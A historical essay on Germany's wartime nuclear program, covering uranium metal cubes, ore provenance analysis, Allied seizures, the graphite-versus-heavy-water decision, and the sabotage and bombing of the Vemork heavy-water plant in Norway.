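
### From oxide to metal cubes

Auer passed its oxide to Degussa, a Frankfurt metals company, which turned it into metal. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) credits Degussa with almost all of the project's oxide as well as its metal, probably because Degussa owned Auer.

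By late 1940 the two companies had produced enough oxide for the physicist Karl Wirtz to put 6.8 tonnes into one experimental pile in Berlin. No later German pile contained more uranium. Germany produced uranium metal more slowly. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses figures from the historian David Irving to put German metal output for the whole war at about 13.7 tonnes, an average of less than 3 tonnes a year from 1940 to 1944. By April 1945 the American plant at Ames had produced 64 times the German total.

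The Germans had nevertheless started well ahead. They were making uranium plates a centimetre thick by about August 1940, two years before the Ames group made any metal.

German physicists disagreed about what shape the metal should be. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, used alternating layers of uranium and moderator. Kurt Diebner's group at the Army's proving ground in Gottow hung uranium cubes in the moderator. Heisenberg eventually accepted that the cubes wasted fewer neutrons, and Degussa produced them in 1943 and 1944. Each was 5 cm across and weighed about 2.3 kg. Park and colleagues put the total at about 1,110 cubes, weighing 2,572 kg. The rest of the metal went into plates and powder, and some of it was probably melted down and reused. Heisenberg's Leipzig group lost one pile, containing 570 kg of uranium, in an explosion in 1942.

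The cubes were crudely made. Koeth and Hiebert (2019), in *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube*, examined one that reached them in Maryland in 2013 with a note saying that it came from "the reactor that Hitler tried to build". Bubbles had left large holes in its faces during casting, and somebody had filed notches by hand in two of its edges to hold the cable. Park and colleagues measured the density of a cube at 18.53 grams per cubic centimetre, against 19.01 for solid uranium, but calculated that this made almost no difference to a reactor. Impurities mattered more, because they absorbed as many neutrons as about 7 parts per million of boron would. An American heavy-water reactor, CP-3, went critical in 1944 with 2,493 kg of uranium. Park and colleagues calculate that a reactor made of German cubes would have needed 2,994 kg, a fifth more, with the same amount of heavy water.

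The armed forces wanted uranium metal too. Armour-piercing shells need a dense core, for which Germany normally used tungsten, and uranium is almost as dense. Speer recalled that tungsten imports from Portugal stopped in the summer of 1943 and that he then ordered uranium cores. He seems to have misremembered the date or exaggerated the stoppage. According to Hansard for 26 October 1943, Portugal had sent Germany about 2,000 tons of tungsten ore the year before. In May 1943, the U.S. State Department complained in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Portugal (Fish)* (1943), that Portugal had just made a new tungsten agreement with Germany. Portugal did not agree to a total ban on tungsten exports until 5 June 1944, as Stettinius announced in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in Portugal (Norweb)*.

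The Stack Exchange discussion describes a uranium shell for 3 cm automatic cannons, with a 350-gram projectile that could pierce 100 mm of armour at 300 metres. It calls the metal "depleted uranium", but this must be a mistake, since depleted uranium is a by-product of enrichment and Germany had no enrichment plant. If the projectile was solid uranium, Germany's entire wartime output of the metal would have made about 39,000 rounds, and the cubes about 7,300. Shell production could have used up the physicists' metal very quickly. It is not clear that it took any of their metal, but an armaments minister who was saving uranium for reactors would be unlikely to have ordered its use in shells.

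### Tracing the metal to its mine

Germany had ore from both Joachimsthal and the Congo, and either could have gone into its reactor experiments. Mayer, Wallenius and colleagues (2015), in *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s*, analysed surviving samples to find out which was used. They tested powder from one uranium cube, a slice of another from the museum at Haigerloch, and pieces of a metal plate from Wirtz's experiments. They also tested yellowcake, a partly refined uranium compound, from the laboratory of Hahn and Strassmann.

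Researchers dated the metal by measuring its thorium-230. Uranium-234, a rare isotope present in all natural uranium, slowly decays into thorium-230. Purifying and casting the metal removes the thorium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After 60 years there are fewer than two atoms of thorium-230 for every 10,000 of uranium-234, which is enough to measure. The plate dated from August 1940, give or take four months. The most precise result for a cube was September 1943, give or take six months.

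The group looked at traces of other elements to identify which mine the uranium came from. Rare-earth elements behave alike chemically, so their relative amounts change little as ore becomes metal. The metal, the yellowcake and a sample of Joachimsthal ore all had an unusual amount of europium relative to the neighbouring elements, and smaller amounts of the heavier rare earths. Ore from Shinkolobwe had a quite different pattern, without the europium anomaly.

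The second test used strontium, whose isotopes vary with the type and age of the rock. The ratio of strontium-87 to strontium-86 is between 0.703 and 0.707 in Joachimsthal ore, while a sample of Congolese concentrate had a ratio of 0.711.

| Sample | Strontium ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.7037 | ±0.0033 |
| Plate | 0.7078 | ±0.0010 |
| Yellowcake | 0.7071 | ±0.0030 |

All three values agree with Joachimsthal within their uncertainties. The yellowcake's value is only just distinguishable from the Congolese value, so the rare-earth pattern is stronger evidence. Mayer and colleagues also found only natural traces of plutonium-239 and uranium-236, which form when neutrons strike uranium, so none of the samples had been in a working reactor.

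The plate's origin is unsurprising, because Degussa made it only about three months after the invasion of Belgium. The cubes are more informative, because their uranium still came from Joachimsthal in 1943, when Germany had held the Belgian stocks for three years. However, 1943 is when the cubes were cast, so Degussa may have made them from older metal, and Mayer and colleagues tested only two of more than a thousand. World Nuclear News' *US scientists working to solve Heseinberg cube mystery* reports that American researchers are using the surface coatings to establish whether other cubes came from similar batches. The results so far suggest that Joachimsthal could supply most of what the experiments needed, which would explain why so much Belgian material was left in 1945.

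### The Allied seizures and the bombing of Oranienburg

In 1944 Groves sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the German project had progressed and to collect uranium. Ferreiro (2022) describes how the team seized Congolese ore near Antwerp and in southern France, then shipped it to the United States. According to the U.S. Army's account, nobody told the French government about the material from Toulouse.

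That autumn the team learned that Auer had taken over a French company, Terres-Rares, and moved its large stock of thorium to Germany. Thorium is a possible nuclear fuel, so the Americans feared that the German project was more advanced than they had thought. ORAU's *Alsos and the Nazi Thorium* (1996) explains that Auer moved the thorium because it expected to lose its wartime business and planned to sell radioactive toothpaste. The company held the patent and had drafted an advertisement promising "radioactive brilliance".

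The same investigation helped confirm that Auer processed uranium at Oranienburg, which would be in the Soviet occupation zone after the war. Nevington War Museum's *ALSOS Missions* says that by early 1945 the Americans were also determined to keep German nuclear materials and scientists from the Soviet Union. Since American troops could not reach Oranienburg before the Soviets, Groves asked General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to have the plant destroyed. On 15 March, 612 bombers attacked it with about 1,370 tonnes of high explosive and 160 tonnes of incendiaries. The encyclopedia article *German nuclear program during World War II* says that Riehl later found the plant mostly destroyed when he visited with Soviet officials, who knew exactly why the Americans had bombed it.

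The largest stock was at Stassfurt, also in the future Soviet zone but within reach of American troops. On 17 April Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who commanded Alsos, seized about 1,000 tonnes of uranium ore and compounds there, most of it from Belgium. The Americans and British removed the material before Soviet forces arrived. The usual figure is 1,100 tons, but HISTORY.com's *Americans seize 1,100 pounds of uranium* (2009) gives pounds, which understates the amount by a factor of 2,000.

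Ten days later the team dug up 659 uranium cubes from a field near Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. Heisenberg's group had buried them after taking apart its last pile, and Heisenberg had fled by bicycle with some cubes in his backpack. Koeth and Hiebert found records of about 400 more cubes that had belonged to Diebner's group. After the war, dealers offered cubes to American officials for hundreds of thousands of dollars each. The officials replied with the ordinary price of uranium metal, about $6 a pound, or $30 a cube.

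The seizures and the bombing did not affect the German bomb effort, because Germany surrendered less than two months after the Oranienburg raid. They were meant to keep uranium from the Soviet Union, whose search teams still found about a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany.

### Which shortage held Germany back

The amounts Germany held can be compared with what a reactor or a bomb program would have needed.

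| | Uranium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| **Held by Germany** | |
| Metal cubes | 2.6 |
| All metal made during the war | 13.7 |
| Ore and compounds recovered by the Western Allies | about 310 |
| **Needed** | |
| Smallest heavy-water reactor using German metal | 3.0 |
| Irradiated uranium for one Nagasaki-type bomb | 24 |
| First load of one Hanford reactor | 230 |

Germany had enough ore to start a bomb program. The 310 tonnes would have filled one Hanford reactor, with 80 tonnes left over, and could in principle have yielded plutonium for about a dozen bombs. Hanford had three reactors, so a German program on the American scale would eventually have needed another mine. But Germany never came close to running out of ore. The metal it made contained less than a twentieth as much uranium as the ore it still had at the end.

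Uranium metal was much scarcer. If Germany had irradiated all 13.7 tonnes in a reactor as the Americans did at Hanford, it would have obtained about 3.4 kg of plutonium, a little over half of what one bomb needed. But 13.7 tonnes was more than four times the minimum for a first reactor, even if some of the metal was no longer usable. The last German pile was much further short of heavy water.

The metal shortage looks like the result of a small program rather than its cause. The Ames group overtook Degussa within three years, despite Degussa's long lead. To supply a production reactor, Degussa would have had to make purer metal and expand under Allied bombing, but no one asked it to supply one.

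The decisions that kept the program small came before the uranium ran short. In December 1941, with the German army stalled outside Moscow, the Army's research chief, Erich Schumann, told the institutes that uranium work was justified only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. The Army then cut its funding and handed control back to the Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Speer that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a large pile, but no industrial program.

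Historians disagree about whether the physicists wanted more than this. Mark Walker argues that they worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues reject this, pointing out that the physicists never gave the government a workable description of a bomb to base a decision on. They think Germany would have had a small chance of making a few plutonium bombs by 1944 only if it had started a major program by about mid-1940. Both sides agree the state never started one.

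Germany could have given uranium a higher priority, since it spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket and an estimated 10 million on its entire nuclear project. A large uranium program would certainly have taken resources from other weapons. Park and colleagues note that by 1941 steel production met only half of the military's needs, and that coal was also short. But low priority was still the limiting factor for a German bomb program. More ore would not have helped, and more uranium metal would have helped only with a first reactor, for which Germany also lacked the heavy water.

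## Why Germany depended on heavy water and the United States did not

A heavy-water reactor needed about 5 tonnes of heavy water, and the only plant that made it for Germany in quantity was at Vemork in Norway. The United States built four heavy-water plants, but its plutonium reactors used graphite instead. German physicists also considered graphite but gave it up after a measurement in January 1941 that was partly wrong. Historians still disagree about how much that mistake mattered.

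### Why a fertiliser company made heavy water

The simplest way to concentrate heavy water is electrolysis. An electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and ordinary hydrogen comes off about six times as readily as deuterium, so the water left in the cell grows richer in deuterium. But natural water contains so little deuterium that nearly all of the water has to be split to enrich what remains. Waltham calculates that 2,700 litres of natural water yield one litre that is 10% heavy water.

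Waltham says this takes 320 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, which is far too high. Splitting a litre of water takes about 6 kilowatt-hours, so splitting 2,700 litres would take about 16 MWh. The 320 MWh figure is more reasonable for a litre of nearly pure heavy water. Splitting water until the remainder was 99% heavy water would use almost 100,000 litres and nearly 600 MWh for each litre of product. A plant can save some of this by burning the hydrogen from the later stages back into water and feeding it in again.

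At 320 MWh a litre, making 5 tonnes of heavy water in a year would take about 165 megawatts of continuous power. The Vemork power station, the largest in the world when it opened in 1911, could produce 108 megawatts. Nobody would have built power stations just for heavy water. But Norsk Hydro, which owned Vemork, was already splitting large amounts of water to get hydrogen for making ammonia fertiliser. Companies without cheap hydropower usually got their hydrogen from coke or natural gas, and so had no enriched water left over.

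Jomar Brun, who ran Norsk Hydro's hydrogen research, and Leif Tronstad, a scientist in Trondheim, drew up a plan for a heavy-water plant. Norsk Hydro built it beside the power station without knowing whether anyone would buy the product. In August 1934 the company shipped its first order, a litre of 0.43% heavy water, to a college in London. By January 1935 it was selling heavy water of more than 99% purity for about 50 cents a gram, a tenth of the American price. The customers were mostly physicists and biologists, and some doctors hoped heavy water might treat cancer.

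Sources disagree about how much the plant could make before the war. Waltham and a German Army report of 1942 both give 20 litres a year, or about 22 kg. But the plant had 185 kg in stock in March 1940 after only five years of making pure heavy water, so it must have averaged at least 36 kg a year. The 20 litres may have been the output of a typical early year. After Germany occupied Norway, the chemical company I.G. Farben took control of Norsk Hydro and raised production to about one tonne a year by early 1942. By then the Army was preparing to expand the plant to 4 or 5 tonnes a year, about enough to fill one reactor annually.

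### The French stock goes to Cambridge and Montreal

Early in 1940, French intelligence learned that Germany wanted to buy Norsk Hydro's heavy water and to arrange large regular deliveries. In March it sent Lieutenant Jacques Allier to Norway. Norsk Hydro, which was partly French-owned, let him have its entire stock of 185 kg and gave France first claim on all the heavy water it would produce.

Allier suspected that German agents were following him, so he booked himself and his cargo on two flights, one to Amsterdam and one to Scotland. He took the flight to Scotland with 26 cans of heavy water. German fighters forced the Amsterdam plane to land in Hamburg, where officials searched it. Germany invaded Norway less than a month later, which made the French claim on future production worthless.

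The cans reached Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris, but the Germans were advancing on the city before his group could do much with them. Hans von Halban drove the heavy water south and stored it first in a women's prison and then in the condemned cell of another prison. Convicts serving life sentences carried it from the cell to a vehicle. On 17 June it left Bordeaux with Halban and Lew Kowarski on a British coal ship, strapped to pallets that would float if the ship sank. Joliot stayed behind, and when the Germans questioned him, he said the heavy water had been on a neighbouring ship, which a mine had sunk. The French also moved about 8 tonnes of uranium oxide to Morocco, where it stayed for the rest of the war.

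The removal set Germany back less than it might seem, because Vemork could replace 185 kg in about ten weeks once it was making a tonne a year. The main effect was to leave German physicists with almost no heavy water for experiments in 1940.

In Cambridge, Halban and Kowarski mixed the heavy water with uranium oxide in an aluminium sphere, which they spun at 20 revolutions a minute to stop the oxide from settling. They measured enough extra neutrons to be confident that a larger amount would sustain a chain reaction. But they were several tonnes short of what a reactor needed, and nobody outside German control could supply the rest. The British company ICI planned to produce heavy water in Britain, but the government shelved the plan and asked the Americans instead.

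Halban took the original 185 kg of heavy water from Norsk Hydro to Montreal in the autumn of 1942. That November, the head of Canada's research council asked for the first year's output of the new plant at Trail in British Columbia, about 6 tonnes. But the United States had paid for the plant and was buying everything it made, and in 1943 it let the Chicago laboratory build a heavy-water reactor. The Chicago reactor started in May 1944, and the Canadian one in September 1945. The group that had first proposed heavy water as a moderator therefore waited more than five years for enough of it, although uranium was available for much of that time.

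### The measurements of graphite in Heidelberg and New York

A nucleus's capture cross-section, expressed as an area, measures how likely it is to capture a neutron. For slow neutrons, boron's is about 200,000 times carbon's, so five boron atoms among a million carbon atoms double the number of neutrons that graphite absorbs. Calcium, iron, titanium and vanadium absorb at least a hundred times less per atom than boron, but graphite usually contains much more of them.

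Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, which comes from coal or petroleum, to about 2,400 °C in an electric furnace. Raising the temperature to 3,000 °C boils off most of the metal impurities but not the boron, which forms an extremely stable compound with carbon. In the 1940s, the only practical way to get low-boron graphite was therefore to start with low-boron coke.

German physicists knew that boron impurities could make graphite unusable in a reactor. In March 1940 Georg Joos reported to the Army that briefly passing a current of 300 amperes through graphite did not remove the boron. Of the carbons he tested, only those made from sugar and starch had no detectable boron, and he proposed having a few kilograms made. Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor could not work if carbon's capture cross-section was above 7.8 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres).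 Werner Heisenberg had estimated the cross-section at 3 millibarns, which was below that limit.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested this in Heidelberg. For Bothe and Jensen (1941), in *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit*, the material was electrographite from the Siemens company, probably the purest carbon that anyone in Germany made in large quantities. They built a sphere of it 110 cm across, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the sphere into water. They then took readings with and without a layer of cadmium around the graphite, which blocked slow neutrons returning from the water. The difference showed how quickly those neutrons disappeared on their way towards the centre, and from this they calculated the diffusion length, *L*, a measure of how far slow neutrons drift before a nucleus absorbs them. They expected 61 cm and got 36. The capture cross-section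 follows from

σ_a = 1 / (3*N*²σ_s*L*²)

where *N* is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume and σ_s is the scattering cross-section, the chance that a neutron bounces off a nucleus. The graphite came out at 9.2 millibarns, three times what Heisenberg had estimated for carbon.

To find out whether impurities caused the difference, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kg of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. If impurities were the cause, the ash should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed only 7%. They therefore attributed most of the absorption to carbon itself, whose absorption cross-section they put at 7.5 millibarns. They concluded that even carbon free of mineral impurities would hardly work as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched.

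They mistakenly assumed that any boron would stay in the ash, when much of it had escaped as a gas. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle found between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million in the same graphite and suggested this explanation. By March 1942 he had narrowed the figure to between 6 and 8.

Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in New York had the same problem at almost the same time. In the first days of January 1941, Fermi burned some graphite from the Speer company and found that the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as the measured boron content implied. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping. The physicist at National Carbon who had measured the boron thought this unlikely, and the company refused to look for a way to make boron-free graphite because the research would take too long. At the time, Szilard thought beryllium and heavy water were more promising.

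The Americans, however, kept looking for purer graphite. In the winter of 1941–42, two of their physicists visited the Pennsylvania factory of Speer, which had found that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery was unusually pure. They persuaded Speer to stop lining its furnaces with dirtier coke, although this halved the yield. In May 1942, a test pile built with the new graphite came within half a percent of a self-sustaining reaction. The government then gave the graphite the highest production priority of the war and ordered National Carbon to make 250 short tons (227 tonnes). National Carbon used purer coke, ran its furnaces hotter and for twice as long, and washed its workers' clothes in boron-free soap.

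*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data.

| Material | Capture cross-section (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million by weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon AGX | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer, with Kendall coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
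| National Carbon AGOT, made for the Chicago reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

Impurities in the Siemens graphite absorbed five times as many neutrons as the impurities in American AGOT graphite. Even the ordinary American graphites that Fermi started with were considerably purer than the best German graphite.

### Did Bothe's mistake decide the matter?

Heisenberg blamed Bothe, saying in a 1967 interview that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment because nitrogen absorbs neutrons. Park and colleagues calculate that 1% air would have more than doubled the absorption, whereas Bothe's result agrees closely with the prediction from Hanle's boron figure. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, still calls the measurement mistaken but describes the experiment as well conceived and well executed.

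Bothe and Jensen also used too low a scattering cross-section, which raised their result by about a fifth, but Fermi used nearly the same value. Park and colleagues find that Bothe would have got 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon if he had used the better value he adopted in 1944 and had known about Hanle's boron. The Manhattan Project used 4.9, so a much better measurement of carbon does not explain the Americans' success.

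The Army also knew about the boron before it made its decision. Its review of February 1942 acknowledged that the graphite had contained boron and that carbon's true cross-section was probably lower than measured. But the reviewers ruled graphite out because they thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. This makes it hard to argue that Germany gave up graphite simply because nobody had spotted Bothe's mistake.

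Waltham says the physicists had worked out further steps for purifying graphite, but the Army refused to pay for trials. Erich Höhne, a former Siemens manager, wrote to Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that Höhne was probably right, and that the authorities had not been interested enough to look into it. But Höhne may have been thinking of hotter furnaces, which would have removed metals and left the boron.

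Park and colleagues argue that graphite really was impractical for Germany. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and then had to use various cokes made from coal. A method of removing boron with chlorine did not exist until 1947. A former student of Bothe's calculated in 1980 that a reactor could have worked with the Siemens graphite, but Park and colleagues note that it would have been impractically large.

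They are probably right about the quality of German coke, but their argument that steelmakers needed the coke is weaker. The Chicago reactor used only 350 tonnes of graphite, while German coal shortages ran to tens of millions of tonnes. No one in Germany searched for clean carbon on the scale that the Americans did. Joos's sugar was a possible source, but expensive and uncertain. Sugar is 42% carbon by weight, so 350 tonnes of carbon would have taken at least 830 tonnes of sugar. Hanle later found boron in some sugars, and the carbon they produced was a light foam that needed compressing.

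The most likely explanation is that Bothe's mistake made purification look pointless for a few months, and that the project's low priority then kept anyone from trying it. American manufacturers had also told Szilard that purer graphite was not worth pursuing, much as the German Army's reviewers concluded, but the American government later put enough money and authority behind the request to change the manufacturers' minds. The Germans also had less reason to persist, because by January 1941 they had controlled Vemork for more than half a year, and Höcker's calculations showed that heavy water would multiply neutrons about ten times as well as carbon for the same amount of uranium.

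### Why Germany built no heavy-water plant at home

The Army first considered copying the Norwegian process in Germany, but Germany did not have the cheap electricity it required. Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, preferred catalytic exchange. When hydrogen gas and water mix in the presence of a catalyst, deuterium tends to move from the gas into the water until the water holds three or four times as much of it as the gas. Repeating this in several stages concentrates the deuterium with much less electricity than electrolysis alone. In 1941 the Germans made Norsk Hydro start installing a catalytic exchange plant at its own expense.

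At the end of that year, Harteck and the chemist Klaus Clusius proposed a heavy water plant in Germany. The Army chose to expand production in Norway because it was cheaper. But two months later, an Army review described new processes that could be added to existing German fuel plants and power stations, and predicted that they would produce many times the Norwegian output.

A rough comparison suggests why the Army hesitated. The American plant at Trail, which used catalytic exchange, cost $2.6 million to build, or about 6.5 million marks at the official exchange rate. That is nearly two-thirds of the 10 million marks Germany spent on its whole nuclear project, but only about 0.3% of what it spent on the V-2 rocket.

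Germany returned to the idea of a domestic plant after the Allies attacked Vemork, but disputes with I.G. Farben over prices and patents delayed the project. Meanwhile, Germany's existing heavy water was absorbing moisture from the air and becoming less pure, and the physicists had no plant to repurify it.

Karl-Hermann Geib, who worked at I.G. Farben's Leuna plant, devised the best process in 1943. It used hydrogen sulphide, which exchanges deuterium with water without a catalyst. At low temperatures deuterium tends to move into the water, and at high temperatures more of it moves into the gas. The gas circulates between a hot tower, where it picks up deuterium from water, and a cold tower, where it transfers that deuterium to other water. Because the gas is reused, the plant does not need a supply of electrolytic hydrogen. Most of the large heavy-water plants in North America used this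 process after the war, but Germany never built one. The Soviets took Geib to Moscow in 1945, where he disappeared after asking the Canadian embassy for asylum and being told to come back the next day.

The American chemist Jerome Spevack independently developed the same process at Columbia University. The Manhattan Project did not use it during the war either, because hydrogen sulphide and water corrode equipment and the plant would have needed a lot of scarce stainless steel.

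### The American insurance policy

The United States started building heavy-water plants in 1942, before it knew whether graphite would work. Harold Urey, who had discovered deuterium, favoured a heavy-water reactor. According to the Nuclear Museum, he thought it would need only about 10 tons of heavy water and would be simpler than the helium-cooled graphite reactor then under consideration. The Manhattan District's *The P-9 Project*, the official history of the heavy-water program, describes the plants as insurance against delays in graphite production. The planners also worried that Germany might discover another use for heavy water.

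Trail was the obvious place to start because no other plant in the United States or Canada made enough hydrogen by electrolysis. Its owner, Consolidated Mining and Smelting, used hydropower to make ammonia for fertiliser, as Norsk Hydro did. The new exchange towers took hydrogen from the ammonia plant, transferred some of its deuterium to water and returned the gas. They raised the heavy-water content from 0.015% to 2.3%, and electrolysis completed the enrichment.

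The other three plants, which the chemical company DuPont built at government munitions works, distilled ordinary water. Heavy water boils at 101.4 °C, so steam from boiling water contains slightly less of it than the liquid does. Because the difference is small, the process needed eight stages of towers and an enormous amount of steam, some of which the munitions works could spare.

| Plant | Planned output (tonnes a month) | Construction cost |
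|---|---|---|
| Trail, British Columbia | 0.45 | $2.6 million |
| Morgantown, West Virginia | 0.36 | $3.5 million |
| Wabash River, Indiana | 1.09 | $7.9 million |
| Alabama Ordnance Works | 0.73 | $3.3 million |

All four plants fell behind schedule. Construction at Trail took only ten months, but the plant began in June 1943 at about 16 kg a month and did not reach its planned output until December 1944. The three distillation plants averaged 1.03 tonnes a month between February 1944 and August 1945, less than half of what their designers had expected, partly because the first towers leaked. Output improved after engineers repaired one pair, but they left the others alone because by early 1945 the project expected to have enough heavy water soon. Distillation was also expensive, with running costs of about $186 per pound of heavy water, whereas Trail's eventually fell to $24.

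Even so, the four plants together were making about 1.5 tonnes a month by early 1945, more than Vemork would have made in a year at its early 1942 rate. The United States had spent $17.3 million building them, around four times the cost of Germany's entire nuclear project, although its production reactors did not use heavy water.

### How heavy water became a chokepoint

Heavy water was scarce for everyone in 1940, but it was a chokepoint only for a program that had no other moderator. The Soviet Union had only 2 or 3 kg in March 1943 and little prospect of importing more, but it could make graphite and used that in its first reactor. If Germany had destroyed the heavy water plant at Trail, the Chicago and Montreal laboratories would have lost some experiments, but the graphite reactors at Hanford would still have started when they did.

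Germany depended on Vemork because it had given up graphite and decided not to build a heavy water plant at home. Both decisions saved money, and neither seemed dangerous while Germany controlled Norway. Reversing either would have taken time. On Trail's timetable, a German plant begun in January 1942 would have started production that November and reached full output in the spring of 1944, if bombing and I.G. Farben's disputes did not delay it. The Army did not order one, so German physicists had to rely on a single building in an occupied country. Vemork's former head of hydrogen research, Jomar Brun, was helping the Allies plan how to destroy it.

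## The attacks on the Norsk Hydro plant and their effect on the German reactor

Between November 1942 and February 1944 the Allies tried four times to keep Vemork's heavy water from Germany. They sent two commando forces, bombed the plant and sank a ferry. The operations killed 81 people, 36 of them Norwegian civilians, and probably deprived Germany of about 3 tonnes of heavy water, twice the amount in its last experimental reactor. The loss may have kept German physicists from getting a reactor to work before the war ended, but Germany would almost certainly not have had an atomic bomb even without the attacks.

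### Operation Freshman, November 1942

Leif Tronstad, who had helped design the heavy-water plant, sent the British reports on it from occupied Norway and then fled to Britain. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017), he opposed bombing the plant because the heavy-water cells were in a basement under layers of concrete and metal, and a stray bomb might hit the tanks of liquid ammonia and endanger people in the nearby town of Rjukan. The British therefore decided to send soldiers.

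On 18 October 1942 four Norwegians parachuted onto the Hardanger Plateau, above the plant, to prepare a landing site for British gliders. They belonged to Company Linge, the Norwegian branch of Britain's sabotage service. Helberg, one of the four, recalled in *The Vemork Action* (1947) that the plane dropped them in the wrong place. They spent more than two weeks hauling their equipment over ground that a good skier could have crossed in a day or so.

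On 19 November two bombers took off from the north of Scotland, each towing a glider with 17 men aboard. The telephone line between the first bomber and its glider had already failed, so the crews signalled with lamps. Near the Norwegian coast the first bomber's compass failed, and the pilots could not find the right valley. They turned for home, but the tow rope iced up and snapped, and the glider hit a mountain by the Lysefjord. The second bomber and its glider both crashed near Egersund.

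Science Norway's *Heavy water mission that failed* reports that 41 men died, everyone except the crew of the bomber that returned. Its figures for each crash imply that 18 of them died in the crashes or soon afterwards. The Germans took the other 23 prisoner and killed them, following Hitler's recent order to execute commandos.

Ion Drew, who co-wrote a book on the Allied war graves in the area, doubts that the men would have survived even if they had landed safely and blown up the plant. They were supposed to escape to Sweden on foot in late November, and none of them could ski. In training they had learned a few Norwegian phrases, such as "I'm going to the dentist".

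Operation Freshman destroyed no heavy water, and a map in the wreckage showed the Germans that Vemork was the target. They searched every house in Rjukan, doubled the sentries at the plant, laid mines and installed floodlights.

### Operation Gunnerside, February 1943

The four Norwegians stayed on the plateau through the winter, living partly on boiled moss until their leader shot a reindeer on Christmas Eve. Six more men from Company Linge parachuted in on 16 February 1943. They landed far from the planned site and waited several days for a storm to pass before the two groups met.

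A guarded bridge led to the plant across a deep gorge. A local contact had told the group that nobody could cross the gorge itself, but Helberg went down in daylight and found a way. On the night of 27 February nine men climbed down to the half-frozen river and up the other side, then followed a railway line to the fence. They waited half an hour after the midnight change of guard so that the men coming off duty would fall asleep. Then they cut through the fence with metal cutters that their leader, Joachim Rønneberg, had bought in Cambridge on a day off.

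Rønneberg and one other man crawled into the basement through a cable tunnel, and the other two members of the explosives team entered through a window. They fixed charges to the heavy-water cells and shortened the fuses from two minutes to 30 seconds so that nobody would have time to remove the charges. After the explosion, a guard looked out, shone a torch at the factory and went back to bed. Neither side had any casualties. The explosives team skied more than 300 km to Sweden.

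The museum puts the loss at about 500 kg of heavy water, while Segalstad (2013), in *Notes on the history of nuclear physics*, gives 900 litres, which would weigh almost 1,000 kg if pure. Both figures could be right, because the plant concentrated heavy water in stages and some cells held a weaker mixture. If heavy water made up half of the 900 litres, they would contain about 500 kg of it. The lower figure is therefore the better measure of what Germany lost.

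The Germans had the plant working again by April or May. It produced about 100 kg of heavy water a month, so they lost another 200 to 300 kg during the stoppage. Gunnerside thus set Germany back by seven or eight months of production. The historian Per Dahl calls the operation "a qualified success".

### The American bombing, November 1943

After production resumed, the Allies judged Vemork too well guarded for another commando raid. On 16 November 1943, about 140 American bombers attacked in daylight. They dropped 711 bombs, at least 600 of which missed the plant, and the raid killed 22 Norwegian civilians.

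As Tronstad had predicted, the cells in the basement survived with little damage. But the Germans expected more raids, so they stopped making heavy water at Vemork and prepared to move the equipment to Germany. Reader and Clark (2013), in an exchange with Segalstad in *Notes on the history of nuclear physics*, credit the bombing with forcing the Germans to abandon the plant. At 100 kg a month, Vemork would have made another 1.7 tonnes by April 1945. The bombing therefore denied Germany more than twice as much heavy water as Gunnerside did, though it did much less damage to the cells.

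### The sinking of the ferry Hydro, February 1944

In late January 1944 London telegraphed a resistance fighter hiding near Vemork, asking him to confirm that the Germans were moving the heavy-water equipment to Germany and to say whether he could prevent it. NOVA's *See the Spy Messages* reproduces the telegram. The shipment would travel by train to Lake Tinn and cross it on a passenger ferry, the *Hydro*.

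The saboteurs knew that sinking the ferry would kill their neighbours. They told London they doubted the result would be worth German reprisals, and asked for an answer that evening if possible. London replied that destroying the heavy water was very important.

Knut Haukelid, who had taken part in Gunnerside, boarded the ferry at night with two helpers and hid a time bomb in the bottom of the hull. A watchman caught them, but he believed their cover story and let them carry on. The watchman who relieved him at six o'clock died in the sinking. The *Hydro* sank on 20 February in about 400 metres of water, killing 14 Norwegian passengers and crew and four Germans. Twenty-nine people survived.

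Some people soon doubted that the barrels had contained heavy water. The Germans had put no special guard on the shipment, and several barrels floated. Heavy water is about a tenth denser than ordinary water, so a full barrel should have sunk. London asked the resistance to check whether the Germans had substituted dummies. The Germans collected the floating barrels and sent them to Berlin.

Divers could not reach the wreck, so the question of whether the shipment was genuine stayed open for 60 years. Then the marine archaeology group Promare used a remotely operated vehicle to raise an intact barrel, number 26, for the NOVA television documentary *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005). Promare's *Hitler's Sunken Secret*, a short account of the expedition, reports that analysis confirmed the barrel held heavy water. The concentration also matched the German record for that barrel, so the shipment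 was genuine. The barrels that floated had probably been only half full.

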